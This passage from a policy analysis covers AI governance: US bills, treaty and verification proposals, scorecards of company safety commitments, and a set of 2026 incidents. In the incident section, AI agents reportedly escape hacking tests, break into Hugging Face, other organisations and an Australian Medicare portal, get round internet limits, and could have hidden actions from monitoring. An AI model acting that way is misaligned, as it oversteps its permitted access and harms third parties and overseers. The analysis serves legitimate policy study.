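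A narrow security bill probably has the best chance of getting past Trump, whose officials already accept that government should test models for weapons risks. Gottheimer seems to reason the same way. He told an audience in November that Congress could not "boil the ocean on day one" but could start with national security and critical infrastructure.

### Proposals for a treaty

None of these bills would bind a Chinese laboratory that doesn't operate in the American market. Supporters of a treaty argue that some dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or a system that escapes human control, would reach Americans wherever the model came from.

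The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce those limits strongly. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed it at launch. The call leaves the list to governments but gives examples of what they could prohibit, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting systems copy themselves without permission. With under a month left, governments have not agreed on any such limits.

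The next month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It goes further than a red line, which forbids a particular use or behaviour, because it would forbid building the system at all.

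The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that the United States and China would lead. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and makes owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so an unregistered owner could not easily break the limit. But the limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's, and would stop companies from developing frontier models as they do now.

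Amodei makes a milder proposal, that governments coordinate the pace of progress without a permanent ban. WLRN reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with his call for a slowdown. Their agreement doesn't commit anyone to a particular limit.

### The game of mutual restraint

All these proposals assume that countries would do better if they all restrained AI development than if they raced. Whether they could keep to such a deal depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose to restrain or race. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the country concerned.

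| What they do | Case 1: A's result, B's result | Case 2: A's result, B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A races, B restrains | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
| A restrains, B races | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In case 1, whatever B does, A does better by racing. Racing gives A 5 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if B races too. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

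A treaty can change the result if cheating costs more than it gains. When B restrains, A gains 2 by cheating, so A complies if

probability of detection × penalty > 2.

Inspectors need a better than 20% chance of catching A if the penalty is 10, and a better than 50% chance if it is 4. A would lose the same amount, 4, if B found out in time and started racing too, because A's result would fall from 5 to 1. B's threat to leave the treaty could therefore enforce it without a court or sanctions, as long as detection was more likely than not.

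The danger is that cheating might bring a decisive lead. If racing alone were worth 50 to A, the gain from cheating would be 47, and a penalty of 10 would not deter A even if B was certain to find out. B's threat to start racing would also have little effect once A had won. Inspectors would have to catch a violation before it produced a decisive lead, perhaps within weeks.

In case 2, A prefers restraint as long as B restrains too, because 4 is better than 3. A leader might see things this way if a race risked creating a system that not even the winner could control. A still races if it expects B to race. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will restrain. Restraint gives A an average payoff of 4q, and racing gives it 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so restraint is better when q is above one half. Information good enough to convince each side that the other is probably holding back is therefore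 sufficient, without a penalty.

Different risks may belong to different cases. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains much if a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, so agreeing on safeguards against that looks like case 2. Hacking ability is closer to case 1, because each government might want to use it against the other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without inspectors, probably because neither country wanted to give up that control.

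Leaders' views of the risks matter as much as the risks themselves. A president who considers an AI takeover a hoax has no reason to see the race for more capable models as case 2. Better information about China would not be enough to persuade him to hold back, so a treaty would need penalties.

### Would China join?

China publicly favours international rules more than the United States does, although the usual objection to a treaty is that China would refuse to join, or would join and cheat. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions under the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and Xi Jinping has since promoted a world AI organisation. Several leading Chinese researchers went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where they joined Western colleagues in proposing red lines, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves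 without human approval.

But China gives up little by supporting a UN institution while the United States opposes one, and scientists who sign a statement don't commit their government to anything. In its 2023 initiative, China stresses national sovereignty and doesn't offer to admit foreign inspectors to its data centers. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, which suggests China would ask for relief from American chip controls in return for limits on training.

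The dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 gives them a channel, but in mid-November its emergency mechanism was still not working and safety warnings were only a topic for discussion. Trump then travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi and attend the APEC summit, where he rejected global regulation in his speech.

Working warnings would help most in case 2, where each side mainly needs to know what the other is doing. They would also make it less likely that one government would mistake an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. They would not limit what either country builds, so the evidence doesn't show whether China would accept a binding limit. The only way to find out is to offer terms, and the present US administration doesn't want a treaty that sets such limits.

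### Could inspectors check?

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. A developer needs about 29,000 H100 chips to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. With cooling, those chips draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could count them as they leave the factory. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a big data center, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

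In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers report their training runs honestly. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of it. If the results matched the fingerprints, the record was probably honest. If a chip had fingerprints that appeared in no record, its owner had been training something undeclared.

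In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined how states could check rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips without learning each other's secrets. They described six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Several layers are better than one because a cheat has to defeat them all. If three layers each had a 30% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it is about 66% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In case 1, that would be enough to deter cheating even with a penalty of 4.

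Baker and colleagues also found that developers had yet to build or properly test much of the equipment. The layers may also fail together, since a government determined to cheat could tamper with devices and threaten whistleblowers at the same time. A chip that reports to foreigners could help them spy on its owner, which would worry both Washington and Beijing.

Progress in training methods makes the task harder every year. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and about 2,900 chips could train it in 100 days. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites.

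### The nuclear comparison

Treaty supporters often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. AI training also depends on a scarce physical input, chips, which inspectors could count. But a finished model is a file, and someone who steals it can copy it without any of the chips that trained it. Chips also have far more legitimate uses than plutonium, so finding a warehouse full of them proves very little.

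Another weakness is that inspections can miss sites a state hasn't declared. In the 1980s the agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the programme was discovered in 1991, states negotiated an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places. An AI treaty that covered only registered data centers would have the same weakness.

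Negotiators can also limit a treaty to what they can check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement might similarly start by covering only the largest training runs, although smaller models could become dangerous in the meantime.

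### The Senate's two-thirds rule

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, the new Democratic majority would need 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favor. Doubts about verification have decided such votes before. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, after opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected.

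Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. The United States and China could instead pass matching laws, each of which would lapse if the other country abandoned its own. Both routes require a president who wants the limits, because Congress can't negotiate with China itself.

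All of these routes would require American law to bind American companies. China would have little reason to trust a US promise to restrain training if OpenAI or Meta could ignore it without penalty, and the voluntary testing agreements give officials no power to stop them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not be enough either, because they depend on a finding about a particular model and expire after 90 days. A treaty that capped training would require Congress to pass something closer to the Sanders and Casar bill, with a fixed limit that applies before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

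## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

A legal limit on AI development would add little if companies kept to similar limits voluntarily. Supporters of voluntary policy expect companies to keep their promises, at least when their reputations are at stake, while supporters of binding rules expect companies to drop promises that become expensive. The view that the two approaches support each other depends on companies keeping enough promises to produce useful tests and methods. AI companies have been making promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have compared some of those promises with what the companies did.

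### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outside experts;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
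- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish their models' abilities, limits and suitable uses;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students and workers benefit from it.

The companies intended to keep their voluntary commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in 2025 but did not cancel the commitments.

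Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company secures its weights against hackers, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

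Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. It is hard to say, for instance, how much a company must do to "protect children".

Companies earned an average of 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the original signatories' businesses better, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean those companies tried harder.

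Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it scores Palantir at zero for the first figure and 100% for the second. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies got no points. The best average, 92%, was for helping people recognise AI-generated content, but companies that make no sound or images got those points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

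Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they signed testing agreements in 2024. Other developers have signed agreements since, so some of these scores are out of date.

The study can't show how many promises the companies kept. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish. Companies have good reason not to describe in detail how they protect their model weights. A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the evidence came from the companies themselves. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

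The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models for dangers anyway, because an embarrassing model is bad for business. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they did to keep a promise about six months after making it. That would help outsiders judge whether the promise made a difference.

### The Seoul commitments and later scorecards

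At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of severe risk the company would find intolerable and how it would keep the risk from its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level, so it can avoid having to stop by choosing a high one.

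Outsiders can easily check whether a company published a document on time. Seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that one signatory, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had no published framework, and recommended that another, the French company Mistral, publish a full framework.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry.

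They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. So most of them could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks promise, so the low scores do not show that companies broke their promises. The promises are often too vague to break. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

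The Future of Life Institute's scorecard is newer and broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators with evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts gave letter grades in six areas, and the overall grade is the average. The table also shows whether each company signed the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
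|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | Not graded | F |

The seven Seoul signatories received grades from B- to F, so a signature alone is weak evidence of what a company will do. Four of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower overall grade in July, and only Meta got a higher one. The two editions aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

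The Index has the same weakness as the White House study, because the institute can't verify what companies say. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own call for a ban on superintelligence, so a company can lose credit without breaking any promise.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

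### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Anthropic has given the most detailed explanation of its decision to drop a commitment. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became able to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If the company couldn't get the safeguards ready in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause.

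Anthropic (2026) said that the danger levels were much harder to identify than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

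The company also blamed politics and cost. It had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but they had prioritized competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. In a report on protecting weights from the most capable state hackers, RAND had called the necessary level of security "currently not possible".

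Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can do the work of a large research team, and a rival with weak safeguards is a month behind. Neither condition applies, so the policy doesn't require a delay, even though competition would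 put the most pressure on the company to continue in this situation.

The old pledge was less firm than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI point to a footnote that let the company loosen its safeguards if a reckless competitor created an extreme emergency. In the second version, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger levels without equivalent protections.

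Anthropic says the situation in which it would have had to pause alone had not arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Its record on smaller promises is mixed but mostly good. In May 2025, it introduced the stricter safeguards its policy required for biological and chemical risks, but that same month it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In October 2024, it reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. These lapses were small, and outsiders might never have learned of them if Anthropic hadn't published them, but the company also decided how to respond to them.

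The loss of the pledge drew less hostility than might be expected. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they saw that the old policy gave it a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level. Version 3.0 also requires the company to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, but Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it more honest to break a commitment openly now than to break it quietly later. He objected, however, that the company now relies on its own judgement that a model's benefits exceed its risks.

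Supporters of binding rules can cite Anthropic's own reasoning that it can't keep a burdensome promise unless its competitors do the same. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Defenders of voluntary policy can answer that Anthropic was right to drop its promise, because keeping it might have left less careful companies in the lead, and that a law could have prevented the company from dropping it.

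### Responsible Care

Older industries have a longer record of voluntary commitments. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's main trade association started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve safety and reduce pollution. At first the association didn't use outside inspectors or punish members that fell short.

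Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with non-members using the annual toxic emissions reports that federal law required from many factories in both groups. They studied about 1,500 companies and allowed for plant size and products, as Lenox told the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members did not improve faster than comparable non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

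In a later paper, Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, described three problems that such programmes face:

- **Adverse selection.** A company with a bad record may gain the most from joining, because membership makes it look better.
- **Moral hazard.** Once it has joined, a company may do less than it promised if nobody checks.
- **Free riding.** A company that stays out still benefits if the programme improves the whole industry's reputation.

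AI companies have similar incentives. A developer that skips expensive tests can benefit from the public trust that its competitors' tests create. But there are only a few frontier developers, and journalists and researchers watch them closely, so skipped tests are harder to hide than they would be for one of 1,500 chemical companies.

A spokeswoman for Georgia-Pacific, a member company, told the Duke Chronicle that the company still considered the programme effective. Georgia-Pacific may have improved, but a company can't tell whether the programme was responsible without a comparison with non-members.

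The programme later became stricter. Basta, a trade journalist, praised its mandatory compliance and auditing. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says his research with Lenox helped bring about improvements. He finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a way to discuss and revise the rules.

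After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect their plants. Its ratings can affect what a plant pays for insurance, and a federal regulator can shut a plant down. Even so, the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. The regulator closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty.

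AI has no equivalent of the chemical emissions figures. Nobody publishes a yearly figure for how close each model came to helping with a weapon, measured the same way whether or not its developer made a commitment. Researchers therefore score company documents, which are easier to improve than company conduct.

### Whether governments keep treaties

Binding rules should be judged by the same test. The largest review of the evidence is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team worked for ten years through 24,096 records from 11 databases, according to the lead author's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

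Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Hoffman and colleagues identified an enforcement mechanism as the one feature negotiators could change that might make treaties in those fields work better. Poirier and Hoffman draw the same lesson in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

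This suggests that making a treaty binding is not enough to make it work. The Council of Europe's AI convention deals with human rights and has no court or sanctions of its own, so it resembles the treaties that mostly failed. A treaty that capped training runs would probably count as a security treaty. Those also had weak results, so it would probably need inspections and penalties to do better.

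The review doesn't show that voluntary promises work, though. It compares treaties with what would have happened without them, and a voluntary code might have done no better. It also covers agreements between states, so it has little bearing on the EU's AI Act or a law from Congress, under which officials can fine a company directly. Usually, no authority has that kind of power over a government that breaks a human rights treaty.

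The 82 studies also cover a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study treaties with good data. An average can hide successes too. Most experts consider the 1987 Montreal Protocol a success. This environmental treaty phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricts trade in them with countries that haven't joined.

### Publication, outside audits and penalties

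Publication lets outsiders detect broken commitments. In the White House study, every company published information about its models' abilities, which also helps to sell them, but few published anything about protecting model weights. The study doesn't prove that publication makes companies behave better, because a study that gives points for public documents will always score companies that publish more higher. Responsible Care provides better evidence. Public emissions data exposed the programme's weakness, and the industry then strengthened it, but the data alone hadn't made members keep their promises.

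An outside auditor can check claims that a company can't safely publish, such as how it protects its weights. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades a vague commitment directly has a lot of room for interpretation. The alternative is to first turn the commitment into specific controls. For example, "We limit access to model weights" could become a rule that a manager must approve every account with access and review the list each month. An auditor could then pick 20 accounts and check that each was approved.

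Such an audit can check whether a company followed its procedures without checking whether its decisions were safe, which is the main question. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review of this limited kind about once a year. The company must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. The White House Accord requires outside audits but doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

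Penalties have the strongest support in the older evidence, from both the chemical industry and the treaty review. But when an AI company writes its own rules, penalties can give it a reason to promise less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. A company that writes "we will pause" therefore risks a fine that it could probably avoid by writing "we may consider pausing." Legislators can avoid creating this incentive by setting the minimum content themselves, as the EU's Code of Practice does in part.

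All this evidence shows which features accompany compliance, but it may not show what causes it. Suppose ten countries already intend to cut a tariff and ten don't. If only the first ten join a treaty with penalties, every member will comply, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. Governments may accept penalties in trade deals because they already intend to comply. Likewise, companies that invite auditors may be the ones with the least to hide.

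The inference is weakest for the most important promises, those to pause at a set danger limit. Researchers can count published frameworks and late tests, but they have never observed a developer that reached its own limit and had to choose between a costly pause and breaking its promise. Chemical companies and governments also faced expensive choices, but those choices usually could not put them permanently behind a competitor.

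The EU's enforcement powers make a better comparison possible. Since August 2026, the same developers have had some duties that carry fines in Europe and other commitments that are only voluntary. If they improved faster on the duties than on the voluntary commitments, over several years and on measures that outsiders could check, that would be much better evidence that penalties work.

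## What the 2026 incidents showed about voluntary testing

That comparison will take years, but the events of 2026 already allow a narrower test. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both agreed to US government testing in 2024, disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers or got round limits on internet access. The test is whether a voluntary check before release would have covered each incident, and whether a legal duty would have.

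### The four incidents

On 16 July, Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

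In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model, and said the research model was mainly responsible. The agents had also got into other companies' systems and part of OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff decided the test could continue.

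OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models were doing hacking exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and a mistake had left that environment connected to the internet.

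Anthropic began the review on 23 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It initially reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The Australian case began on 19 June. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. The portal holds aggregated figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and called it "obviously unacceptable" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

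Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the 97 days between the breach and its announcement, based on documents released by the Australian government. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review of billions of training and test runs. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The news took nine more days to reach the office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced the breach five days later.

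The fourth incident, on 20 September, was the mildest. An OpenAI model in training, which should have had no access to the live internet, found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI itself disclosed the event within days.

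### Which checks would have covered them

The table compares the incidents with a voluntary government check before release, the EU's duty to report serious incidents, and the AI Kill Switch Act, the pending US bill most directly concerned with incidents. The EU column relies partly on judgement, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models still in testing.

| Incident | Stage | Voluntary check before release | EU reporting duty | AI Kill Switch Act |
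|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Evaluation | No, because the main model was for internal use only | Yes, according to a Commission official, though a company could challenge this | No, because the bill excludes structured testing |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | Evaluation | No, because the company was running its own tests | Only if the break-ins affected the EU market | No, because the bill excludes structured testing |
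| OpenAI agent and Medicare | Training or evaluation (accounts differ) | No, because the agent was internal | Probably not, because the known effects were in Australia | Probably not, because the bill covers systems offered to third parties |
| OpenAI's September run | Training | No, because the model was unfinished | Probably not, because it caused no known harm | Probably not, because the bill covers systems offered to third parties |

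A voluntary check before release would have come too late to prevent any of the four incidents. The government's August framework applies to nearly finished models, and three of the incidents happened before it existed. Making the check compulsory, as Representative Gottheimer proposes, would not have changed the result, because the damage occurred before the models were released or involved models that were never meant for release.

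The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties, which would leave out an internal model at any stage. The bill also excludes structured testing, though that exclusion might not cover an ordinary training run.

Two voluntary measures, the White House Accord and the federal incident practices of October, apply during training, but companies that ignore them face no set penalty.

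The FRONTIER Act would come closer than the other bills, because its outside assessors could see the largest developers' records without waiting for a release. They would still need to find a few bad runs among a huge number of ordinary ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic had to.

A government test might also have given an early warning if a model showed the same tendency there. Nolan (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one of two incidents reported in late July. But tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's six bad runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500. If that rate applied to a government test, and the runs were independent, testers would have about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in in 1,000 runs and would need about 16,000 runs for an even chance.

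The true odds could be quite different, because four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same organisation and all six depended on a faulty test environment as well as on the model. The calculation mainly shows why developers' own records matter, since they cover every run and a visiting tester sees only a small sample.

### What a reporting duty could have changed

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August. A 15-day legal deadline like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act would have required it to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI identified the breach.

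The report would also have gone to the US Department of Homeland Security. Australia would have depended on American officials to pass it on, just as it would have depended on Brussels if EU law had applied. An agreement between governments to share incident reports would deal with that problem directly. France's G7 proposal included one, and the United States declined to join.

The EU's duty to report existed before any of these incidents, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, after three of them had occurred. A reporting deadline also does little while staff misjudge what they are seeing, and OpenAI later conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

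Existing computer intrusion laws apply whether or not a model is on sale. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Reuters that policymakers should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones. But criminal cases could be difficult because prosecutors often have to prove that a person intended to gain access without permission. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

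A negligence claim might fit better because it requires proof of carelessness rather than intent, and the missed warnings would be relevant evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

### When the test itself is dangerous

The Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic break-ins both happened while companies were measuring how well their models could hack, which the US government also wants to know. Anthropic's models ran without the usual safeguards, which the company says would have blocked the break-ins.

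More testing, whether voluntary or compulsory, could lead to more break-ins if the test environments are not secure. Anthropic concludes that these environments need the same security as any other system its models run in, and that outside evaluation companies need it too. A law that required hacking tests without setting containment standards would not address the risk of break-ins.

### Faults that testers found first

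Voluntary testing has a better record on faults in products. In July 2025 the US testing center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. In September OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The center had seen the product before launch but found the flaws when it tested the released version, so this was a success for testing after release.

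The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports that year on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that government testers had found a general method to bypass its safeguards, and that it had redesigned them to remove the underlying weakness instead of blocking that one method.

OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a day but took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. In the first case, testers gave the company a finished report about a danger to its own customers. In the second, the company had to admit its own mistake to an organisation that had noticed nothing. Companies have much stronger reasons to act quickly in the first case, so fast repairs are poor evidence that they will report their own accidents quickly.

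In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past them rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The increase is consistent with companies learning from the tests, though they were also improving their safeguards for other reasons.

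METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study the risks of advanced AI, also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This kind of voluntary review could help with incidents like those of 2026 because it doesn't have to wait for a product launch.

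### Pauses and a cancelled release

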